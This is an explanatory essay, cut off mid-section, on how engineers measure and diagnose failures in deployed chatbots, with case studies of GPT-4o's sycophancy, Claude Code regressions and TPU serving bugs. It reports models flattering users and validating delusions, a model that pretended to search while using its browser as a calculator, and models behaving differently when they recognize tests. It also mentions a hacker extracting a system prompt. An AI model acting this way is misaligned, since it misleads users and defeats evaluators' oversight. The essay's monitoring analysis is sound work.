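Serious failures are often so rare that the counts before and after a fix are tiny. Suppose the company receives 12 reports of flattery in the month before the fix and 5 in the month after, with the same traffic. If the model's behavior didn't change, each of the 17 reports was equally likely to fall in either month, and the probability of five or fewer in the second month is 9,402 / 131,072, or about 0.07. If traffic in the second month was a fifth lower, the probability rises to about 0.16. It is higher still if one user sent four of the first 12 reports, because the calculation treats the reports as independent.

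Seeing no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, and it is about 3/n. After 300 clean test conversations, the engineers can be fairly confident only that the flattery rate is below 1%. If the rate had been one in 1,000 all along, all 300 conversations would have been clean 74% of the time. The engineers would need about 3,000 clean conversations to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

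Showing that a rare failure has become rarer takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from ten failures per 100,000 conversations to five, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the engineers would need about 360,000 conversations from each period. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Its absence from such a simulation after a fix is therefore almost no evidence that the failure rate fell.

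### Finding out what would have happened anyway

To check whether the fix lowered the failure rate, developers can compare the fixed model with the same model unfixed, under the same conditions. Few developers have settled routines for this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology consulted about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage, and lists detecting drift, or gradual change in a system's behavior, among the unsolved problems.

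**Replaying logged prompts.** The engineers can run the old and new models on the same conversations:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have both models write the next reply under identical settings.
3. Grade all the replies with the same grader, without telling it which model wrote them.
4. Count the conversations in which only the old model failed and those in which only the new one did.

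News stories, school holidays and new kinds of users cannot explain a difference between the models, because both receive the same messages. The old model has to answer these messages again, even if its original replies are in the logs. Suppose it fails on a certain kind of prompt 30% of the time, and the engineers give the new model only the prompts on which the old one failed. Even if the two models were identical, the new one would fail on only 30% of those prompts, which would look like a 70% drop in failures.

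Williams and colleagues used replay to predict misbehavior before a release, having each new model continue conversations that users had held with its predecessor. They later compared the results with real traffic, analyzing about 1.3 million conversations. For categories of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so 54% of the time.

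Replay's predictions were sometimes far off. In one misbehavior, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4, but it occurred 35.2 times. The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between their simulation and the real product rather than to changes in what users asked. Replay also covers only one reply, so it can fail to show that a fix wears off as the user keeps pushing. It reduces but doesn't eliminate the problem of models behaving differently when they recognize a test. An automatic detector mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests, compared with labeling at least 98.9% of conversations in the usual test suites as tests, and its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

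The company can also release the fix to most users and keep a random group, perhaps 5%, on the old version for a few weeks. Both groups use the chatbot in the same season and read the same news, so any difference in their failure rates that is too large to be chance comes from the fix. The hospital trial exposed the false 38-point improvement this way. The company should randomly assign users rather than conversations, since one person's conversations resemble each other and the chatbot may remember earlier ones.

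Withholding the fix from some users for comparison leaves them with a version that the company believes is harmful. The company can shorten the delay by randomizing only who receives the fix first. When failures are rare, a small comparison group also gives an imprecise estimate of the failure rate. If the old model fails ten times per 100,000 conversations and the held-back group has 100,000 conversations, the engineers should expect about ten failures, and a count of ten is compatible with a true average from about 5 to 18.

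If the fix has already gone out to everyone, engineers can use an interrupted time series. They estimate the trend and seasonal pattern in the weekly failure rates from many weeks before the fix, then project them forward. The effect of the fix is the gap between this projection and the actual rates. They should also track something that news and seasons would affect but the fix could not. For a fix aimed at flattery, this could be the rate of flattery in another model with similar users. If flattery fell equally in both models, the fix probably did nothing.

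This method needs the date of the fix. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) covers the related problem of detecting a change at an unknown time, using rules that raise an alarm quickly while limiting false alarms. Limiting them matters when a company monitors many categories, because a rule with a 5% weekly false alarm rate for each category would produce about ten false alarms a week across 200 unchanged categories.

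Comparing failure rates before and after a fix requires using the same grader for both. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two samples of answers from the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and whatever remains shows how much apparent change is noise. Using the same AI grader before and after mostly cancels its biases, unless the change is entirely of a kind the grader can't detect. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the grader, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. He also counted six rewordings of one question as a single observation, since their answers tend to agree.

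The grader should not know which version it is judging. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer service bots, warns that a grader that knows the version could learn to rely on the label instead of the behavior.

Even if the grader stays the same, a failure rate can mislead when the questions are lopsided. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. It initially reported that accuracy at recognizing 500 prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, a result that was widely covered, including in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Critics writing in AI Snake Oil pointed out that the test contained only primes. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime and the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't, so neither could do the task.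 A revised version of the study tested both kinds of number and found a fall from 84% to 51%. On the original test, an update that restored the old guess would have looked like a large improvement, even if the model were no better at recognizing primes.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, the company estimated that undesired responses had become 65% to 80% less frequent. It gave three kinds of evidence:

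| Area | Fall in real traffic since the August 15 model | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers on automated tests, August and October models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% and 97% |

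OpenAI published no counts or error ranges for the drops in the failure rate in real traffic, but chance probably doesn't explain them. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is more than half a million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

The before-and-after design is a bigger concern. The baseline model came out in August, amid the flood of news stories that Kirgis and colleagues describe, and that month's conversations may have been unusually hard. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI measured the failure rate among challenging conversations, so having fewer such conversations would not by itself lower the rate, but a shift toward milder cases would.

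In the same period, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models. The lower failure rates in real traffic therefore cannot show how much the retrained model contributed. For suicide and self-harm, the company credited both the model and the additional safeguards. Its definitions of a bad response were also changing, and it warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. It used the same definitions to train and judge the model, so the lower rates show closer agreement with OpenAI's guidelines, but not necessarily that users were better off.

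The clinicians' ratings don't depend on an automatic grader, though clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They compared the October update with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than with the August version of GPT-5. GPT-5 had already scored as much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on an outside benchmark that summer, so some of the improvement probably came before the update.

The automated tests do compare the August and October models, but OpenAI chose the test cases in a way that favors the newer one. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each failed on a different tenth of all prompts, then on a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second could score 100%. Part of the jump from 27% to 92% may come from this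 selection. The rest may well be real improvement, because OpenAI had trained the new model on exactly these situations. On the older tests in the same addendum, most scores rose by one to nine percentage points.

The best evidence that the model's behavior improved comes from outside OpenAI. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues tested the developer version of ChatGPT's GPT-5 model with the same 14 opening prompts that another researcher had used in mid-August. Both times, an AI model played the user and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August, harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing delusions, outweighed helpful ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviors outweighed harmful ones by about as much. GPT-4o, tested in the same way, stayed about level, so a change in the testing procedure is unlikely to explain the result. The study is small and dates the change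 only to a window of several weeks, but together with OpenAI's evidence it makes a real improvement likely. It doesn't support the 65% to 80% figures, which describe other conversations and another measure.

OpenAI could have estimated how much the model itself contributed to the drop by replaying a random sample of August conversations on both versions, or by giving the update to randomly chosen users first. A follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026), describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary chats with and without these notes, but it reported safety gains only for conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations.

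Results since then have been mixed. On *DelusionEval* (2026), a fixed test set for behavior linked to delusions, GPT-5.4 gave delusional responses 15.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. But in real traffic, Williams and colleagues found that responses encouraging emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, compared with the 10.6 predicted by replay. These rates are for the Thinking models, which reason before they answer, not the Instant model that OpenAI had fixed in October.

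## What does undoing a change show that adding a countermeasure does not?

Even when a fix lowers the failure rate, how much it reveals about the cause depends on the kind of fix. A revert only undoes a specific earlier change. A countermeasure adds something new to offset the failure, and the cause may remain in place. OpenAI's instruction against goblins in the Codex prompt was a countermeasure, because the model had already learned the habit.

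Suppose the company with the flattering chatbot adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to match the user's enthusiasm, and flattery rises that week. The engineers give the line a 30% chance of being responsible. They could leave it in and add an instruction not to flatter. That instruction might work 80% of the time whether the flattery came from the new line, the thumbs-up reward or the gushing example answers. Its success would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the line was responsible would stay at 30%.

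They could also delete the line. This might stop the flattery 95% of the time if the line was responsible, and perhaps 5% of the time, by coincidence, if it wasn't. If the flattery stopped, that ratio of 19 would raise the probability that the line was responsible from 30% to 89%. Replaying the same conversations with and without the line would make a coincidence even less likely.

This reasoning requires that the two versions differ only in the suspected change. Rolling back server software usually means restarting the servers, and a restart alone can clear a fault. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users may continue to flatter them after a revert because it still has notes from the week when it flattered them. Changes made in training are the hardest to undo separately, because returning to a copy of the model saved before an update also removes everything else the model learned from the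 update.

Even a clean revert shows that the change made a difference but not how. The line about enthusiasm may have led the model to praise bad plans directly. Or it may have weakened an older line asking for candor, in which case many other cheerful instructions would have done the same. Engineers who know only that deleting the line worked might ban its wording and then write a different line with the same effect.

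### When a failure needs two changes

A change can also make a difference only because another change is present. Suppose the company releases three changes on the same day. Change A is the line about matching the user's enthusiasm, change B gives the model notes from the user's earlier conversations, and change C shortens its answers. The model flatters only when it has both the instruction to be enthusiastic and notes about what the user is proud of. These are the flattery rates for every combination:

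| Changes present | Share of replies that flatter |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A | 1% |
| B | 1% |
| C | 1% |
| A and B | 9% |
| A and C | 1% |
| B and C | 1% |
| A, B and C | 9% |

One engineer reverts A, the prompt line, sees the rate fall from 9% to 1%, and reports that the prompt line caused the flattery. Another restores A, reverts B, the notes, sees the same fall, and reports that the notes caused it. Both are right that the change they reverted made a difference, but wrong if they call it the only cause. Crediting each change with the eight-point drop that followed its removal would account for sixteen points, twice the actual increase.

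Testing each change separately before release would have misled the company in the opposite direction. The old version flatters 1% of the time with only A, only B or only C, so all three changes would look harmless. Programmers often trace a fault by finding the change after which it first appeared. Here, they would blame whichever of A and B the company added later.

Reverting one change at a time doesn't distinguish this pattern from some others. If the failure needed A together with either B or C, only reverting A would stop it, so A would look like the sole cause even though A alone doesn't cause the failure. If A or B alone were enough, no single revert would stop the failure, so none of the three would look like a cause. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes distinguishes these cases.

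Each change doubles the number of combinations, so ten changes have 1,024. Engineers can shorten the search by putting back half of the changes at a time. If neither half causes the failure alone, the failure needs something from each, and they can keep one half in place while they search the other. Measuring an interaction, meaning how much the effect of one change depends on another, takes about four times as many conversations as measuring the average effect of one change with the same precision, if the conversations are divided equally among the combinations.

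These tests are cheap for prompts and serving code. When the changes are in the training, each combination needs its own trained model.

### Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. It changed the prompt as a countermeasure late on Sunday, then began rolling back the update on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The prompt change was the first fix many people heard about. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had "found an antidote." Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions. Pliny had copies from before and after the change, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison. The old prompt told the model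 to "match the user's vibe," and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Willison described the old prompt as the one that had caused the sycophancy.

He later added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer than the flattery. The new prompt, a temporary workaround, had both deleted that line and added an instruction against flattery. Deleting the line alone would have provided evidence about its effect, but an instruction against flattery could work no matter where the flattery came from.

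The rollback was much better evidence. The older model didn't flatter users this way, so something in the update had made the difference. But OpenAI said the update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. The rollback removed all of them at once, so it couldn't show which were responsible.

OpenAI gave two explanations for the flattery in the same week, and the rollback is consistent with both. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its early assessment was that several changes together had caused the problem. OpenAI also said then that user memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

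The evidence for a combined effect was that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then merges them into one model and evaluates it before launch. But its launch process had no test for sycophancy, so a change could have passed its separate test and still made the model flatter people. The earlier tests therefore couldn't show whether the flattery came from an interaction between changes or from a single change. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to train versions with different subsets of the changes and measure sycophancy in each, and OpenAI reported no such runs in its account.

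### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three separate changes in the software around the models:

| Change | Released | Undone or repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
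| Older reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so the tool seemed to be getting worse in no consistent way. When Anthropic restored the effort setting on April 7, the bug in idle sessions continued for three more days. Anyone who expected the complaints to stop after that revert could have concluded that the effort setting was harmless. Complaints about the length limits after April 16 could also have been mistaken for evidence that the April 10 repair had failed.

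The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic had lowered the default because long reasoning sometimes made the tool appear frozen. The company's own tests had already found slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, so the revert was not the only evidence for the diagnosis. Users could also switch back to high effort and compare, though most kept the default.

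The second change was supposed to save users money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the tool was meant to clear the older reasoning once. The bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.

Reverting the change would have restored the reasoning, but it wouldn't have shown whether the harm came from the bug or from clearing the reasoning even once, as designed. An engineer would need to know which before trying the saving again. Anthropic found that with every request after an idle hour, the tool asked for only the latest block of reasoning. The company believes this also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, since the altered conversations no longer matched the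 copies stored for cheap reuse.

Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problem at first, partly because of an internal experiment with message queuing. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning also acted as an accidental countermeasure, suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff who tested the public version missed it too. If the engineers had turned the March 26 change on and off in those sessions, they would have seen no difference and might have wrongly ruled it out as the cause. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug. When it later gave the faulty code to two models, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding software, but Opus 4.6 did not.

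#### Removing the prompt line by line

The third change was a prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in most final answers. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, the company used a broader set of tests and ran more ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits. Opus 4.7 had come out on the same day as the limits, but Opus 4.6 showed the drop too, which helped separate the effect of the prompt from that of the new model. xAI had used prompt ablations in 2025 to look for the instructions behind offensive posts by its chatbot, Grok.

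When engineers check many lines on many tests, some 3% drops will appear by chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be chance. The ablation does not show which limit did the damage. The 25-word limit may have stopped the model from working through a problem between steps, or the 100-word limit may have made it leave useful details out of its answers. Removing one line at a time also measures each line's effect only with all the others in place. Anthropic said that the limits, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt coding quality, so the same words might do less harm in a different prompt. And if two lines give the same instruction, deleting either one alone may change nothing, making both look harmless.

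#### Workarounds that users took as confirmation

During the investigation, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, examined five conversations a user had sent. The effort setting was high throughout, so the lowered default could not be the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and its answers were correct on the turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model adjust how much it reasons on each turn, and suggested turning it off for the time being. One user replied that this made a huge difference, while another was still getting poor results. Anthropic's final report does not list adaptive thinking among the three causes.

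The enthusiastic reply was weak evidence for Cherny's theory, because a fixed amount of reasoning could improve answers regardless of what had made them worse. The pattern in the five conversations was better evidence because it linked the errors to particular turns, but it could not show whether too little reasoning caused the errors or something else on those turns caused both.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), a news report for software developers, treats another workaround as confirmation. A Reddit user said that some instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic's revert. The user wrote a script to counter five bad habits, which ran before the model edited a file or handed work to another agent, and reported better results. InfoQ wrote that this improvement "validates the postmortem's diagnosis" that the length limits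 had lowered quality.

However, the user blamed the instructions to be brief, a rule against rereading files, and training that favored confident, plausible answers. A script that counters all three would help if any one of them caused the problem. Even if the length limits had done no harm, reminding a careless model to check its sources could improve its work. The diagnosis is probably right, but the evidence for it is Anthropic's ablation, not the script's success.

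InfoQ also reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first toward editing first, with less reasoning. Her audit is good evidence, independent of any fix, that the tool's behavior changed, but it does not by itself show how much each of the three changes contributed.

### A workaround that hid a fault in Claude

A countermeasure can also hide a fault for so long that engineers forget what it was doing. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how this happened with the software that serves Claude, during a period of poor answers in August and early September 2025.

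When Claude writes, it gives each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. The serving software then picks one at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 99%. Anthropic runs some of its models on Google's TPUs, spreading this work over many chips. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness was set to zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

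By August the engineers thought they had found the cause. The models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the top one could be dropped from the list. The engineers wrote a small program that reproduced this mismatch, which according to Anthropic was the compiler's expected behavior under a setting that allows extra precision.

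On August 26 the company released code that corrected the precision problem. The engineers believed this had fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround. Some answers then got worse. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips handle together). The workaround had been hiding this fault too.

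The workaround's success in December had fitted both explanations equally well, because the workaround protected the most probable token from either fault. The August program was much better evidence. It showed a real precision problem that could make a token disappear, but it did not rule out other causes. This is the case where A or B alone is enough to cause a failure and a countermeasure hides both, so repairing A while the countermeasure is still in place gives no information about B.

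After repairing A, the engineers could have learned about B by removing the workaround in testing and trying many batch sizes and configurations. Even then they might have missed it, because whether the fault appeared depended on the operations that ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Anthropic rolled back the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, which gave good evidence that the code had made a difference. But the fault had been in the compiler all along, and the rollback restored the older code that hid it. A revert can therefore identify the change that exposed a fault without fixing the fault itself.

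Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, called the problem resolved on September 9. Three days later, it added that Claude Opus 3 was also affected, and Anthropic rolled back the code there. The company could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too, as a precaution. Fewer complaints about Sonnet 4 would not have shown that this rollback helped, because Anthropic had corrected, in the first days of September, two other errors affecting the same model.

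Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly slower. Its engineers also wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, which isolated the fault without relying on any change in users' complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who objected that the test for the compiler bug only printed its results. An automatic test that failed when the result was wrong would have warned engineers if the fault came back.

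One of the other two errors involved an interaction between changes. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change to traffic balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Undoing only the traffic change would presumably have returned the share to about 0.8%. That 95% drop would have looked like a cure, but the original error would have remained. Anthropic corrected the routing instead.

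The remaining error, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic rolled it back on September 2 and added tests for unexpected characters.

#### Old instructions as countermeasures

Many lines in a system prompt are old countermeasures, and developers can learn whether one is still needed by removing it. *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Cherny's team deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt when Opus 5 arrived, and nothing broke. Cherny recommends deleting all the instructions for each new model, using the product for real work, and restoring a line only when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

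This routine starts from an empty prompt, so it can miss lines that help only when used together, just as testing A and B separately misses a failure that needs both. It also works best for common failures. After the December workaround came out, for example, a developer who tried a few dozen requests would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Stopping the harm before finding the cause

Engineers often have to act before they know the cause. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Leaving that version in place to study the cause would have been hard to justify. When a failure is doing serious harm, engineers should use the quickest safe fix, even if it is a countermeasure or a rollback of many changes.

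Undoing a change and adding a countermeasure can both destroy evidence. Once every user is back on the old model, engineers see no new failures and can no longer observe the conditions that produced the earlier ones. If they apply two fixes a day apart, they may not be able to tell from users' reports which one worked. A countermeasure left in place can distort every later test, as the December workaround did.

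Engineers can avoid much of this loss by saving the failing model, its prompt, its serving settings and a sample of conversations before they change anything. For GPT-4o, it was worth testing the old and updated models, each with the old and new prompts. Replaying the same conversations through all four combinations would show how much the prompt change reduced the flattery, and whether the old prompt made the updated model worse. Engineers could do this weeks after the emergency.

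Some failures are harder to preserve. The token fault depended on the chip, the compiler and the neighboring requests as well as the model, so a copy of Claude alone would not have reproduced it. In such cases, engineers can stop sending user requests to one faulty server and keep it running on test prompts. Saving conversations can also conflict with users' privacy. Anthropic's rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which slowed the investigation.

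A fix can sometimes provide evidence while it stops the harm. OpenAI's rollback took about a day. If a company moves users back to the old model in random order during a rollback like this, it can compare the two models on live traffic without delaying the rollback.

When the harm is mild and the cause unclear, engineers have more reason to test suspected causes before removing them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex had become worse. The team removed over 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on and off, so that fewer things could be wrong. It also retired some older hardware that had performed slightly worse in tests. Simplifying the system made sense, but if the complaints had then stopped, the team could not have said which flags had mattered.

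The team also tested many suspected causes separately. It found no harm from recent prompt changes, web search or two stray line breaks in the model's input. But performance fell each time Codex summarized a long conversation to save space, and a bug that sometimes made the model switch languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team concluded that it had found no single large cause.

*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a January 2026 report by the outside developer johnzfitch, described a fault caused by a security feature that ran each time Codex started. The report included a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect. The fault first shipped on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. OpenAI's team had tested every version since 0.40, including the affected 0.43, without catching it. Testing suspected changes one at a time can make a harmful change look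 harmless if the tests never create the conditions in which it does harm.

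## Why is retraining a poor test of a single cause?

Engineers can delete one line of a prompt without changing the rest, but they can't isolate a learned behavior this way. Retraining adjusts a vast number of parameters at once, and many of the parameters that help a model flatter users also help it write birthday poems and explain tax forms. If a model stops flattering users after retraining, the change the engineers intended may not be the reason.

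### What an intervention must leave alone

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation is based on interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y, and most of the difficulty lies in saying which ways are right. *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an experimenter who hands out a useless drug. The patients who take it recover more often because of the placebo effect. The drug does not cause their recovery, even though the experimenter freely chose who took it.

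Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set four conditions to rule out such cases. In these conditions, I is the intervention, X is the suspected cause and Y is the outcome.

- I alone determines X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The only path allowed is I → X → Y.
- I does not itself result from anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
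- I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

In his 2003 book, Woodward put the last requirement statistically, saying that the variable I must be independent of any cause of Y that bypasses X.

When an intervention meets these conditions, the effect of changing X from x′ to x is

Y under do(X = x) − Y under do(X = x′)

with the other causes of Y held at the same values. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it means that someone set X to this value instead of merely observing it there. Suppose an enthusiastic manner makes a chatbot's replies both longer and more flattering. Long replies will then be more flattering on average, but padding a reply with extra facts won't make it more flattering.

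For the chatbot, I is the retraining, X is the model's learned tendency to seek approval, and Y is the flattery rate. To test whether X causes Y, the retraining would have to set this tendency to a chosen level and affect flattery in no other way. The engineers would also have to choose when to retrain for reasons unrelated to flattery. But companies tend to retrain when newspapers are writing about a problem, and the same articles change what users type.

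Retraining seldom sets a trait to a chosen level. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish hard interventions from soft ones. A drug trial uses a hard intervention because a coin flip alone decides who gets the drug, so a patient's age no longer influences it. Adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes is soft because their incomes still depend on their schooling and their parents. Fine-tuning is usually soft too. Its result depends on how earlier training left the model, so the same run could leave one model with a strong tendency to seek approval and another with almost none.

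Soft interventions can still reveal causes, sometimes in fewer experiments than hard ones. Eberhardt and Scheines showed that if researchers have measured all the common causes, one experiment with many simultaneous soft interventions is enough to work out which variables affect which. Researchers who can intervene on only one of N variables at a time may need N − 1 experiments. But these results assume that each intervention acts on one variable, independently of the others. Eberhardt and Scheines said in a footnote that their results do not hold in general for "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables together.

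Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes other causes of the outcome besides the one it was meant to change. For example, a therapist who convinces a patient of her own competence may also lift the patient's mood and get her out of the house. *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, meaning that they influence their target without fully controlling it, and that researchers lacked the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from such interventions. It adds that psychologists can realistically hold other factors fixed only across groups, and that a group result does not show what causes what in one person. AI developers have an advantage here because they can copy a model exactly, retrain one copy and leave the other alone.

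Some fat-handedness is unavoidable. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) discusses the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when someone touches them. The movement consists of certain cells releasing potassium, losing pressure and collapsing, so a touch cannot change the movement without changing something in the cells. Similarly, a model's tendency to seek approval consists of parameters and the activity they produce, so no training can change only the tendency.

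Baumgartner and Gebharter treat this kind of fat-handedness as evidence that a part helps make up a whole. They argue that this is the best explanation when researchers can change each by changing the other but can never change the whole on its own. If every retraining that reduced approval-seeking also made models more cautious, approval-seeking and a lack of caution might not be separate causes of flattery.

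### Several interventions under one name

Developers can also go wrong by describing their intervention too loosely. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show this with an invented example about total cholesterol, which combines HDL and LDL. In the example, HDL protects against heart disease and LDL causes it. Each is either high or low. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other, which gives these groups:

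| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

People with high total cholesterol have a 30% risk. A drug that lowers their LDL brings the total down to medium and the risk down to 10%. A drug that lowers their HDL also brings the total down to medium, but raises the risk to 80%. A randomized trial of either drug would give a clear answer, but it wouldn't reveal that the answer depended on how the drug worked. If a diet gave half of its followers each of the two medium patterns, their average risk would be 45%, close to the population average of 48%, so researchers might conclude that total cholesterol hardly matters.

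*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that this ambiguity would remain even in a study without confounding or random error, because total cholesterol is an unsuitable choice of cause. The ambiguity is harmless when every version of the intervention has the same effect. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines made the risk depend only on total cholesterol, so either way of reaching a medium level gave a risk of 30%. But the choice of drug still affected another disease that depended on HDL alone.

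"Making the model less agreeable" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that in 1,000 test conversations the user is right 800 times and wrong 200 times, and the chatbot agrees with 780 of the right users and 120 of the wrong ones. After retraining, it agrees 800 times instead of 900. It may now agree with only 20 of the wrong users, which is what the engineers wanted. Or it may still agree with 120 wrong users but contradict 100 more of the right ones. If the engineers report only that agreement fell by 100, readers can't tell which intervention took place.

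### What one training run changes

Suppose the engineers retrain the chatbot on a few thousand candid replies, which they chose to weaken its approval-seeking. The replies also happen to be short, and many begin by noting what the writer doesn't know. A single run then changes three things, each of which might affect flattery:

```
                     +--> approval-seeking --(?)--+
                     |                            |
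candid retraining ---+--> caution ----------------+--> flattery
                     |                            |
                     +--> style ------------------+
```

Now suppose that the arrow with the question mark doesn't exist, so approval-seeking plays no part in this chatbot's flattery. The chatbot flatters when it passes judgment on a user's work and opens with an undeserved compliment. Caution affects how often it passes judgment, and style affects how often it opens with the compliment:

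flattery rate = share of replies that pass judgment × share of those that open with an undeserved compliment

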